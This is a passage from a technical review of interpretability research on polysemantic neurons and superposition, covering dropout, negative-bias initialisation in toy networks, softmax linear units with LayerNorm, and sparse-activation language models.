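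Results are more mixed in tests that look at the directions of individual features. *Superposition and Dropout* added dropout to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with five features and two hidden dimensions. The network never stored more than two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and these pairs lined up with the hidden units, whereas without dropout the features form a pentagon. Each unit still carried two features, but no feature was spread over both units. The network also performed worse with dropout, and longer training did not make up the difference. Poorer performance alone doesn't explain the result, because a network without dropout had much more superposition when trained only to the same level of performance.

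The amount of dropout also matters. *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* found that low rates pushed sparse features away from the axes of the hidden units, while rates above about 50% aligned them with the axes. The effect at low rates fits Marshall and Kirchner's account, in which noise spreads features over several neurons, but the effect at high rates contradicts it. High rates may have this effect because a feature spread over *k* units escapes dropout entirely with a probability of only (1 − *D*)ᵏ, where *D* is the dropout rate, so spreading it over more units makes it more likely to be disturbed. Dropout generally reduced superposition in both sets of experiments, which is compatible with the coding argument because tightly packed features leave no room for redundancy.

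### Whether accidental mixtures can be removed

If a mixture is accidental, an equally good solution without it exists, but finding that solution may take a lot of resources. The obvious remedy is a wider layer. In the toy model, one neuron per feature is enough for every feature to have its own, but reducing the expected number of accidental mixtures to one takes *n*²/4 neurons for *n* features, or 250 billion for a million features. If a few mixtures are acceptable, the layer can be much smaller, since 50 neurons per feature would leave only about 1% of features sharing a neuron.

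Retraining from different random weights changes which features share a neuron, but not how many do on average. If features settle at random, about 2% of networks with 256 features and 4,096 neurons would have no polysemantic neurons, and with 256 neurons practically none would. Starting each feature on its own neuron would avoid the problem, but this requires knowing the features in advance. Researchers have also tried to steer small networks towards monosemantic solutions by changing their initial biases.

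Resetting only the mixed neuron would probably fail in the toy model. By the end of training, its two features have no weight on any other neuron, and the penalty prevents those weights from growing back. Separating the features would require giving both of them new random weights across the whole layer. Each would then have about a 3% chance of ending up on another feature's neuron in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and about a 50% chance in a layer of 256, where resetting would mostly replace old mixtures with new ones.

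*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a more targeted repair, which is to duplicate the mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and resume training. Ideally, each copy then takes over one of the features. If the noise affects the two features independently, each is equally likely to settle on either copy, so they should separate about half the time. One could repeat the procedure on neurons that stay mixed. The paper does not test this method, which also requires finding the mixed neurons first, a difficult task in a large network.

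### Telling accident from scarcity in a real network

The team left open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental, and whether researchers could tell from the finished network alone. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron can appear to respond to several concepts because they share a word, as a river bank and a savings bank do. Such a neuron may be neither accidentally polysemantic nor forced to be, and researchers would need to exclude these cases before answering either question.

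Even when a shortage of neurons forces features to share, the starting weights can affect which features share a neuron. Retraining a network from different random weights and seeing different pairings is therefore not enough to show that its polysemanticity arose by chance. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features but combined them differently. At all three sizes, almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

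A mixture of features that recurs across independently trained networks is unlikely to be an accident. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong (2026) found that two small language models shared patterns of interference between seemingly unrelated features. Interventions based on these patterns also changed the behaviour of much larger models in predictable ways. This is evidence that some mixing in language models has a systematic cause, though not necessarily scarcity. Individual neurons, however, rarely recur. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 with different starting weights and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another version. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. The others could differ because of accidental mixing, forced mixing or because they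 represent different features.

Comparing layers of different widths could help distinguish accidental mixtures from forced ones. Doubling the width should halve the number of accidental mixtures, while forced ones should disappear once there are enough neurons. But a wider network may also learn more features, which would complicate the comparison. Shi and colleagues warn that the cause of mixing can't be inferred from either mixed responses or spare width. Recovering more features than a layer has neurons would show that some sharing was unavoidable, but not which neurons it affected.

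The features that a neuron mixes could help show whether it became polysemantic by chance or because the layer had too few neurons. A shortage of neurons should mostly affect rare or unimportant features, so a neuron shared by two common, important ones is a good candidate for having arisen by chance, especially if rarer features in the same layer have their own neurons. To test this, one could split the neuron in two and delete an idle one to keep the width the same. If the two features separate and performance does not drop, the layer had room for both.

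Saved copies of the network from early in training would provide another test. If the mixture is accidental, the neuron should have responded unusually strongly to both features at the start. There is some evidence that neurons keep the roles they acquire early. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed neurons that recur across five networks and found that they appear early in training and that over 80% still recur at later stages. But those neurons were selected for being alike across networks, so the finding may not apply to accidental mixtures, which should differ from one network to the next.

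## Small networks steered towards monosemantic solutions

Training can leave features mixed even when a layer has more than enough neurons to represent them separately, so there may be a more monosemantic solution that training did not find. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) looked for ways to steer training towards such solutions. They produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, then found starting values that led to the monosemantic ones much more reliably. Even the most monosemantic networks had a group of neurons that responded to most features.

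### Unmixing 512 features

The data contain 512 features. Each is present in one example in 64, with a random value between 0 and 1, so the average example contains eight. A fixed random matrix *P* squeezes the 512 values into 64 inputs, which means that the features are already in superposition when they reach the network. The network computes

**h** = ReLU(*W*₁*P***f** + **b**)

**y** = *W*₂**h**

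where **f** is the list of feature values and **b** holds the biases. A neuron's bias is a learned constant that it adds to its weighted sum before applying the ReLU. Most of the experiments used 1,024 hidden neurons, two for every feature. There is no ReLU on the output, unlike in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so the hidden neurons have to remove the interference themselves.

The researchers trained networks on three tasks, all with squared error loss. The decoder has to recover the 512 feature values. The re-projector has to output a second random mixture of the features, again 64 numbers, so the features are in superposition on both sides of the hidden layer, as they probably are around the MLP layers of a transformer. The third task is to compute the absolute value of each entry in the difference between two lists of features. Most of the detailed results concern the decoder.

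Because the true features are known, the researchers could present them one at a time at full strength and record how each neuron responds. They scored a neuron by

*r* = (its strongest response to any one feature) / (the sum of its responses to all features)

ignoring negative responses. A neuron with an activation of 0.6 for one feature, 0.2 for another and zero for the other 510 has an *r* of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A neuron that responds equally to all 512 features has an *r* of about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if its *r* was above 0.999. If its strongest response is 0.6, its responses to all the other features must then add up to less than about 0.0006. They admit that the threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons had an *r* of almost exactly 1, so a slightly different threshold would not change the picture much.

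### Equal loss with different neurons

The first experiment varied only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The final losses were practically the same, if anything slightly lower at high learning rates. But at low rates, a large share of the neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the 512 features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons with an *r* between 0.9 and 0.999.

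This network therefore had 513 monosemantic neurons out of 1,024, and nearly every feature had its own neuron. Some of the other neurons were highly polysemantic, and some had such small weights that they hardly affected the output.

Mixing features brought the low-rate networks no advantage, so polysemanticity on this scale is unnecessary for the decoder when neurons are plentiful. It also looks different from the chance collisions of the previous section, which put two features on one neuron. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what algorithm the heavily mixed networks use. The number of monosemantic neurons stopped changing once the loss levelled off, so they suspect that the two kinds of solution are separate minima with no path of equal loss between them, though they did not test this directly. When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept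 rising after the loss levelled off, probably because the network was still learning features too rare to affect the loss noticeably.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) may explain why high learning rates favour negative biases. It studies a small ReLU network trained to find one signal among 200 noisy inputs and report its sign. A negative bias helps by keeping neurons inactive when they receive only noise. The bias started at zero and hardly moved at learning rates below about 0.0006, but it became clearly negative at higher rates. At high rates, each step overshoots and the output weights oscillate. Lowering the bias makes the output less sensitive to those weights, which reduces the oscillation. The biases of an ordinary image-recognition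 network also fell steadily during training at high learning rates.

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found a related effect. The longer they kept the learning rate high, the fewer distinct features were active on each input, which they attribute to the noise of training on random samples. Neither team measured how many meanings a neuron had, and both used training setups different from that of Jermyn and colleagues, so the link to monosemanticity is plausible but indirect.

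### What a negative bias does

A neuron that detects one feature from 64 inputs, each a mixture of features, also picks up parts of the other features. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, and the largest of 511 such overlaps is usually a little under 0.4. A bias that keeps the neuron inactive until its input reaches 0.4 therefore blocks almost any other single feature. In one of the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons began to respond when their feature reached about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, so interference was weaker, they began to respond at about 0.3.

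The same reasoning shows a weakness of *r*, which tests features one at a time. With eight features present, the combined interference has a standard deviation of about √(8 × 1/3 × 1/64), or 0.2. It should exceed 0.4 on 2–3% of inputs, whereas the neuron's own feature is present on only 1.6%. Other features may therefore activate a neuron with an *r* of 1 more often than its own feature does, although most of these false activations would be faint. This estimate is rough, because training can find better directions for the weights, but it means a perfect score on single features doesn't guarantee that a neuron has one meaning over its whole range of activations.

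The five features with two neurons suggest how a network handles this uncertainty. A ReLU neuron can bend the relation between a feature's strength and the output only once. With one neuron, the output is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line. With two, it can rise steeply between about 0.4 and 0.8, where the signal may or may not be real, and then follow the true value closely. The second neuron therefore improves the estimate rather than duplicating the first.

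### Starting from a negative bias

If monosemantic neurons have negative biases, starting with negative biases might lead training to produce them. Jermyn and colleagues lowered all the starting biases by 1. A neuron's weighted input is typically only about 1/8 at the start of training, so no neuron was active. An inactive ReLU neuron passes no error signal back to its weights, so training couldn't begin.

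They solved it by applying weight decay, which pulls a parameter gradually towards zero, to the biases alone. The biases rise until some neurons start to respond, and ordinary training takes over from there. At that point a neuron responds only to the inputs that best match its weights, which presumably helps it specialize before it can respond to everything. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the finished network is at a minimum of the original loss, without the decay penalty.

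With this method, the decoder became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and its loss was as low as before or slightly lower. The re-projector also ended up with roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. The starting bias made little difference as long as it was below about −√*p* (−1/8 for these data), where *p* is the probability that a feature is present. Above this, the number of monosemantic neurons fell sharply. Many language models use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With GeLU, the method worked well only for starting biases in a narrow range around −1.

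The speed of the decay matters more. If the biases rise too quickly, they leave the useful range before the network has learned most of its features, and if they rise too slowly, training takes a very long time. Rare features and harder tasks need slower decay. On the absolute-value task, a starting bias of −1 still left several networks largely polysemantic, and a high learning rate or slower decay was also needed. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses on that task, so the remaining polysemanticity was a training failure rather than a sign that mixing features helped.

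The more common way to get sparse activity is an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the activations to the loss. A strong penalty harms performance, and a weak one leaves neurons polysemantic. In a comparison on the decoder, the negative starting bias gave about as many monosemantic neurons as the best L1 setting, with a comparable or slightly lower task loss. The penalty changes which solutions are best, while the starting bias changes only which of the existing solutions training reaches. The starting bias therefore can't produce a monosemantic network where every good solution is polysemantic. The two methods can be combined.

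### The neurons that stayed mixed

The networks that started with a bias of −1 had far fewer polysemantic neurons, but some always remained. With 64 inputs, exactly 65 neurons had positive biases at every learning rate tested, and these were the highly polysemantic ones. With 32 inputs there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 inputs there were 130. The number of these neurons closely matches the number of inputs, which suggests that they serve a specific function rather than remaining because training was incomplete.

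Jermyn and colleagues investigated what these neurons do by multiplying together the matrix that mixes the features, the weights into the neurons and the weights out of them. The product shows how strongly each feature affects each output through this group. It was close to an identity matrix of limited rank, so the group roughly copies all 512 features to their own outputs, but through only 64 dimensions. An ideal copy of this kind passes on an average of 64/512, or 0.125, of each feature's value. The measured values were between 0.09 and 0.16. The positive biases keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and the output weights almost cancel the effect of the biases on the outputs.

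The copy slightly raises each output in proportion to the apparent strength of the feature. This is useful because the monosemantic neurons output nothing below their threshold, but a faint signal is sometimes real, so the best guess is slightly above zero. A copy through 64 dimensions needs about 64 neurons, which explains the approximate size of the group. The researchers could not explain why the group is always slightly larger than 64.

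Some of the polysemanticity is concentrated in a small minority of neurons. This is less troubling than it would be in an unexplained network, because the group as a whole has a simple description even though its individual neurons don't. The group also could not do the task alone, because a linear map from 64 inputs can recover at most about an eighth of the variance of 512 equally common, independent features. But the paper does not give the loss of a network without these neurons, so it is unclear how much performance depends on them.

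The case also shows that a count of neurons can easily mislead. Since the group computes something close to a linear function, a direct connection from the inputs to the outputs could replace it. The hidden layer would then contain almost no highly polysemantic neurons, but the new connection, which *r* does not measure, would mix the features in the same way. The 64 inputs remain in superposition whatever happens in the hidden layer.

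### Width, sparse connections and crowded inputs

More neurons made the networks more monosemantic. The loss also fell as the hidden layer grew, but only until there was about one neuron per feature. The negative starting bias made no visible difference to the loss in layers of 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly in layers of 256 to 512, and lowered it slightly in larger ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that networks use polysemantic neurons because they have too few neurons. That can't be the only cause, because their wide networks that started with biases near zero often stayed polysemantic even with two neurons per feature.

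It may be impossible to give a language model a neuron for every feature. Bricken and colleagues were still finding rarer features with the largest dictionary they trained. Giving each feature in that dictionary its own neuron would make the layer 256 times wider and increase its computation in proportion. A much wider layer might also still be polysemantic. *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* lists as an open problem whether a small language model with 100 neurons per residual-stream dimension would lose its superposition or pack even rarer features into the extra neurons.

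Jermyn and colleagues hoped to reduce the computation needed for wide networks by removing connections. They fixed a random pattern of connections before training and set the rest to zero. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that a narrower, fully connected network did better for the same amount of computation. A random pattern is crude because it ignores which connections are useful, and later work on language models selects the connections during training.

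The method also fails when too many features are present at once. Monosemanticity was highest with about 16 features per example, a quarter of the number of inputs, then declined smoothly until almost no monosemantic neurons were left at about 128. This fits a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Exact recovery requires the number of measurements to exceed the number of active features by some factor. With more active features than that, the network can only approximate them.

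### From toy networks to real ones

Computing the score *r* requires a list of the true features, which no one has for a language model. The sign of a neuron's bias is not a reliable substitute there, because a negative bias makes a neuron selective without limiting it to one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that recur across independently trained models tend to have large negative biases, and most of these neurons have clear interpretations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), however, links large negative biases to superposition. It describes neurons in the early layers of the Pythia language models that respond to many unrelated word combinations, and these layers stand out for their large input weights and negative biases. Only one word combination can end at a given token, so the combinations that activate such a neuron never coincide.

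Negative biases also make deep networks harder to train. *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (2023) reports that activity stayed sparse during training when the biases started at −0.5 or −1, but that activations shrank from layer to layer until an unmodified network could not learn. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues, 2024) proves that a shifted ReLU, equivalent to a fixed negative bias, makes training deep networks unstable. Capping the activations solved the problem, and the capped networks kept close to full accuracy with up to 85% of activations at zero. These experiments don't show whether each active neuron had a single meaning.

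Adjusting biases has also worked at a larger scale, in sparse autoencoders. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes a training method that adapts the bias of each autoencoder neuron so that the neuron activates rarely but does not stop activating altogether. The method outperformed standard ones on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but it does not change the language models' own neurons.

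Jermyn and Schiefer later joined Bricken and colleagues in trying to train monosemantic language models, but the attempt failed. The team traced the failure to the loss that language models minimize. Unlike the squared error used in the toy tasks, this loss can reward polysemantic neurons.

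## Softmax linear units and the features that pass through LayerNorm

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried to make the neurons of real language models monosemantic by changing the activation function to a softmax linear unit (SoLU), which lets strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. This made many more neurons look monosemantic, but the models predicted text less well. Adding an extra LayerNorm restored performance, though they came to suspect that it did so partly by letting mixed features back in.

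### Competition between neurons

The common activation function GeLU is roughly *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*). The sigmoid is a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input *x*. SoLU replaces it with a softmax, a fraction that also depends on the inputs to the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(**x**)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The neurons' fractions add up to 1, so one can be larger only if others are smaller. Because of the exponential, the neurons with the largest inputs have most of the total.

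In a layer of four neurons, softmax linear units turn the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length, but they become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter as long. A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through at nearly full strength, while a feature spread evenly over many neurons is greatly weakened. Two strong neurons can still be active together, since (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

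In a layer of realistic width, a neuron needs a much larger input to get a large share of the softmax. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and all but one have an input of zero, the remaining neuron needs an input of about 8 to get half the total. With an input of 4, its activation is only 0.07.

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. One would expect this if sharing neurons helps a model and SoLU prevents it. Adding a LayerNorm between the SoLU and the neurons' outgoing weights closed the gap. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model with LayerNorm performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. These models did better on arithmetic and worse on trivia questions, with no consistent difference on the other tests.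 The softmax slowed training by less than 1%.

### Ratings of 660 neurons

Three of the researchers rated neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. For each size, they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from. They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with stronger activations shaded darker. After one or two minutes, they marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

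| Models | Neurons rated per type | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | 240 | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% |

The gap in the first row is nearly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap at 64 layers is about as large as its standard error, so we can't tell from these ratings whether SoLU helped the largest model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated for raters to recognize in two minutes. They also say SoLU may work less well in very deep models.

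The model with only the extra LayerNorm came out about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, which suggests that LayerNorm alone provides about half of the benefit. But with 60 neurons per model, this result is statistically compatible with that of either other model.

Another difficulty is that the raters saw activations from before the extra LayerNorm, after SoLU had shrunk the weak ones. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 4 on one token and 2 on another, with the same softmax denominator for both. The first activation is about twice the second with GeLU but about 15 times the second with SoLU, because the exponential widens the gap. An unrelated token that would be clearly shaded in an ordinary model may therefore have almost no visible shading in a SoLU model, even if the neuron's inputs are the same.

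All three raters found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. For ordinary neurons, two raters gave about 40%, while the third, who was less willing to ignore small activations, gave about 20%. Elhage and colleagues cautiously suggest that the benefit of SoLU may be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability. However, such a rater would also favour SoLU if it only made weak activations harder to see.

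The models still helped researchers find out what neurons do. In the one-layer model, one neuron was active on base64 text, and its outgoing weights made mixed-case strings more likely and English words less likely, so its inputs and outputs supported the same interpretation. The early layers of larger models had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in the middle layers responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. Neurons in the late layers helped spell out words. One was active on "st" and made "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers". The team had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary models, so SoLU made at least some features much easier to find.

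### How LayerNorm restores faint patterns

Because LayerNorm divides by a vector's standard deviation, shrinking the whole vector doesn't change the result. The table shows the effect on SoLU's output in a layer of four neurons, without LayerNorm's learned scale and shift.

| Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
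| (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0) | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) |

In the second row, the mean and standard deviation are both about 0.18, so the activations of 0.37 are one standard deviation above the mean and the zeros are one below it. The first pattern is over five times as strong as the second after SoLU, but the next layer receives exactly the same vector in both cases and can use the faint pattern as easily as the strong one.

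The same argument shows that the softmax denominator has no effect on what the model computes. The denominator is a single number for each token, so it scales the activations of all neurons equally, and LayerNorm removes any common scale:

LN(SoLU(**x**)) = LN(**x** · exp(**x**) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)) = LN(**x** · exp(**x**))

A softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's activation *x* by exp(*x*), then divides by a sum shared across neurons. LayerNorm cancels this denominator, so a model with the activation function *x* · exp(*x*) followed by LayerNorm would train identically, apart from rounding errors, and make the same predictions. Only the activations before the LayerNorm would differ, and those are the ones the raters saw. In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues applied both the softmax and the LayerNorm to separate blocks of neurons, so the denominator cancels within each block.

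Some competition remains, because *x* · exp(*x*) grows much faster than *x*. In the last row of the table, where the third neuron is strongly active, the pattern on the first two almost disappears. After LayerNorm, these two neurons differ from the inactive fourth neuron by only about 0.03, compared with 2 when the third neuron is inactive. A spread-out pattern can therefore have a large effect on the next layer, but mainly on tokens where no single neuron dominates.

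The researchers therefore suggested that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present. The others are spread over several neurons and take effect when no feature with its own neuron is present, because LayerNorm then amplifies them. The researchers describe this as smuggling superposition through small activations. It would explain how a model can have cleaner neurons and still perform as well as an ordinary one.

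### The neuron for "left" and "right"

Elhage and colleagues looked for features that pass through the LayerNorm by collecting examples at a range of activation levels, both before and after it. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples failed to fit the apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it, especially among the weak activations.

One of the researchers then examined a single neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this interpretation. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after the LayerNorm than before. The test was informal, and the researcher knew which examples came from which side of the LayerNorm, but the team thought the difference was too striking to be an effect of bias.

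Even if the sorting was accurate, it does not show whether the model uses these activations. LayerNorm enlarges activations most on tokens where activations across the whole layer are small, so this rescaling alone would produce some increase in unrelated activations. Ablating them would show whether they affect the model's output.

The comparison was also between two points in the same model. Neurons in ordinary models have weak, mixed activations too, and the toy networks that computed absolute values developed them without SoLU. The test therefore shows that polysemanticity remained in a range of activation that the ratings did not examine, but it does not show how much of it SoLU had moved there. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) goes further than the original evidence when it summarizes the result as polysemanticity being pushed into other neurons and the LayerNorm.

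After further experiments, Elhage and colleagues later warned that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly are probably a poor guide for comparing architectures, though still useful for finding a feature that the neuron represents more strongly than others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports the same weakness in current models without SoLU, whose neurons looked less interpretable when weaker activations were included.

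The ratings are therefore good evidence that more neurons had one recognizable meaning when strongly active, at least in models with up to 40 layers, but poor evidence that more neurons were monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more features, but they warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had found all the features. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* thought this made the method dangerous, because people may trust a model that only seems interpretable more than one that is plainly opaque.

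### Did LayerNorm just make training easier?

The researchers originally added the LayerNorm because they thought SoLU's activations might have a scale that made training harder. If scale was the only problem, the recovery in performance would not be evidence that models need superposition.

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023) showed that scale can matter this much in machine translation. In *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, they replaced the ReLU in a transformer's MLP layers with a softmax, without SoLU's multiplication by *x*. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations, and compared the variance of the MLP output with that of the residual stream.

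| Activation function | BLEU | Variance of output relative to residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 34.22 | 0.27 |
| Softmax | 33.08 | 0.01 |
| Softmax with LayerNorm | 34.21 | 0.34 |

With softmax alone, the output was so small that the layer contributed little to the residual stream. Adding LayerNorm corrected this and restored translation quality. ReLU still did better in very wide layers, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the softmax concentrating on too few neurons. They found that the top 0.2% of neurons received over 85% of the total, which left most of the others with too little error signal to learn well.

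This experiment supports the scale explanation but can't rule out smuggling. The LayerNorm came after the layer's outgoing weights, where the softmax denominator also cancels, so the LayerNorm amplified faint outputs on individual tokens as well as correcting the average scale.

LayerNorm in the same position also helps models that have no suppression to undo. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) added a LayerNorm after the activation function of GeLU models, another after the attention layer, and a learned scale for each part of the attention layer. Together, these changes made the gradients, which determine the size of training adjustments, more even across layers. With the same amount of computation, they lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.09 to 20.34 in models with 125 million parameters and from 12.21 to 11.94 in models with 1.3 billion.

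These results also complicate the claim that SoLU does not hurt performance. Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models that had the extra LayerNorm with ordinary models that did not. If the LayerNorm would have improved the ordinary models too, SoLU itself still hurts performance, but this comparison doesn't show it.

A rough calculation suggests that this general benefit is too small to explain the whole recovery. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the improvements in *NormFormer* correspond to reductions in loss of about 0.036 and 0.022. In the SoLU experiments, a loss difference of 0.01 was equivalent to about a 5% difference in model size. At that rate, a model that performs like one 30–50% smaller has a loss about 0.07 to 0.14 higher. The two projects used different data, and all three additions contributed to the gains in *NormFormer*. But SoLU may cause worse scaling problems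 than GeLU, in which case LayerNorm would help it more.

Average scale may not have been the only problem, because a model can learn larger outgoing weights to compensate if SoLU's outputs are too small by a constant factor. Constant weights can't amplify faint patterns more than strong ones, but LayerNorm does this on every token. Replacing the LayerNorm with a single trained multiplier would test whether the difference matters. If performance recovered, scale would be a sufficient explanation. If it did not, the model would need either the token-by-token rescaling or some other help that LayerNorm gives to training. Even a need for rescaling would not prove that the model depends on mixed features, because LayerNorm also amplifies the faint activations of monosemantic neurons.

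In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) looked directly for smuggled features in a one-layer SoLU model, following tests suggested in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*. For each token, they took the lowest 10% of activations before the LayerNorm, ablated the corresponding values after it, and measured the change in loss. They found no distinct group of small activations with large effects, which smuggling might have produced.

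The team also looked for tokens on which the MLP layer mattered but no neuron stood out. If features are spread over many neurons, LayerNorm should amplify these tokens more than others, but it did not. The team wrote the report at a hackathon, did not check the results carefully, and considered the question unresolved. The first test could also miss a feature spread over hundreds of neurons, since each activation might have only a tiny effect. A better test would ablate many weak activations together.

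LayerNorm can therefore certainly make faint, spread-out patterns available to the next layer, but it is not certain that this accounts for most of the recovered performance. Elhage and colleagues attributed at least part of the improvement to this smuggling and called their evidence for superposition circumstantial. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes more broadly that constraining one component may not remove a network's incentive to compress features, and that the whole network may need to be constrained.

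### Later tests of SoLU and similar functions

Repeating the original ratings should be fairly easy. *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* proposed doing so with pairs of small public models that have one to four layers. Each pair consists of a SoLU model and a GeLU model that start from the same weights and are trained on the same data in the same order. Later researchers have used such models, but mostly for other questions.

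In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested whether SoLU and GeLU models represent equally useful information. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear connection between them. In models with three and four layers, feeding SoLU representations into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse, wherever they made the join. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. If so, the extra LayerNorm did not restore everything that SoLU suppressed.

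However, the two combinations differ in their later layers as well as their early ones. Joining two identical SoLU models also worked better than joining two identical GeLU models, so the later layers of SoLU models may be easier to connect to. Brown and colleagues point out that both mixed combinations did worse than joining two GeLU models, so difficulty in training the connection can't fully explain the results. The experiment suggests that the representations differ, but it is weak evidence that SoLU models contain less information.

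Work at OpenAI supports the more general claim that activation functions affect interpretability. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons and scored the descriptions. They experimented with a sparse activation function, and OpenAI reported that training models with different activation functions improved the scores. Scoring neurons this way avoids relying on a few human raters, but a higher score doesn't show where any remaining mixed features are.

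*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) combined SoLU with LayerNorm in small image-recognition networks to reduce interference. If both operations act on the same units, the softmax denominator cancels in these networks too. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an automatic method for describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU language model, because the model's neurons were supposed to be easier to interpret. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the method failed to explain more complex neurons in later layers, and SoLU models remain uncommon.

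SoLU leaves small differences between weakly active neurons, and LayerNorm can enlarge them. The most direct way to prevent this is to set weak activations to exactly zero. *TopK Language Models* (2025) did this in selected layers with a TopK function, which keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If a neuron's activation is zero, rescaling can't recover its input.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and kept only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active on any token. A language model described 100 neurons from the examples that activated them most strongly, then used each description to tell 10 new active examples from 10 inactive ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The language model was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 66.7% for those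 of an ordinary model of the same width, so sparsity made a large difference.

This required a much wider layer. An ordinary model with only 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss, although its neurons scored 60.5%. The test also selected examples in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so weak activations counted less. TopK removes most weak activations, but the eight activations it keeps can still differ greatly in strength, and minimizing the language-modeling loss may still favor neurons that mix features.

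## Forcing activations to be sparse, and why prediction loss still favours mixed neurons

Softmax linear units shrink weak activations but don't remove them. Other designs make most activations exactly zero, in the hope that a neuron that is rarely active will have only one meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but individual neurons still had several meanings, and the team gave up on monosemantic architectures. Some later models with sparse activations have neurons that are much easier to describe, which suggests that the team was too pessimistic about partial success.

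### Three ways to make activations sparse

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, used an L1 penalty on activations in models with up to 2 billion parameters. Training minimized

prediction loss + λ · mean |*h*|

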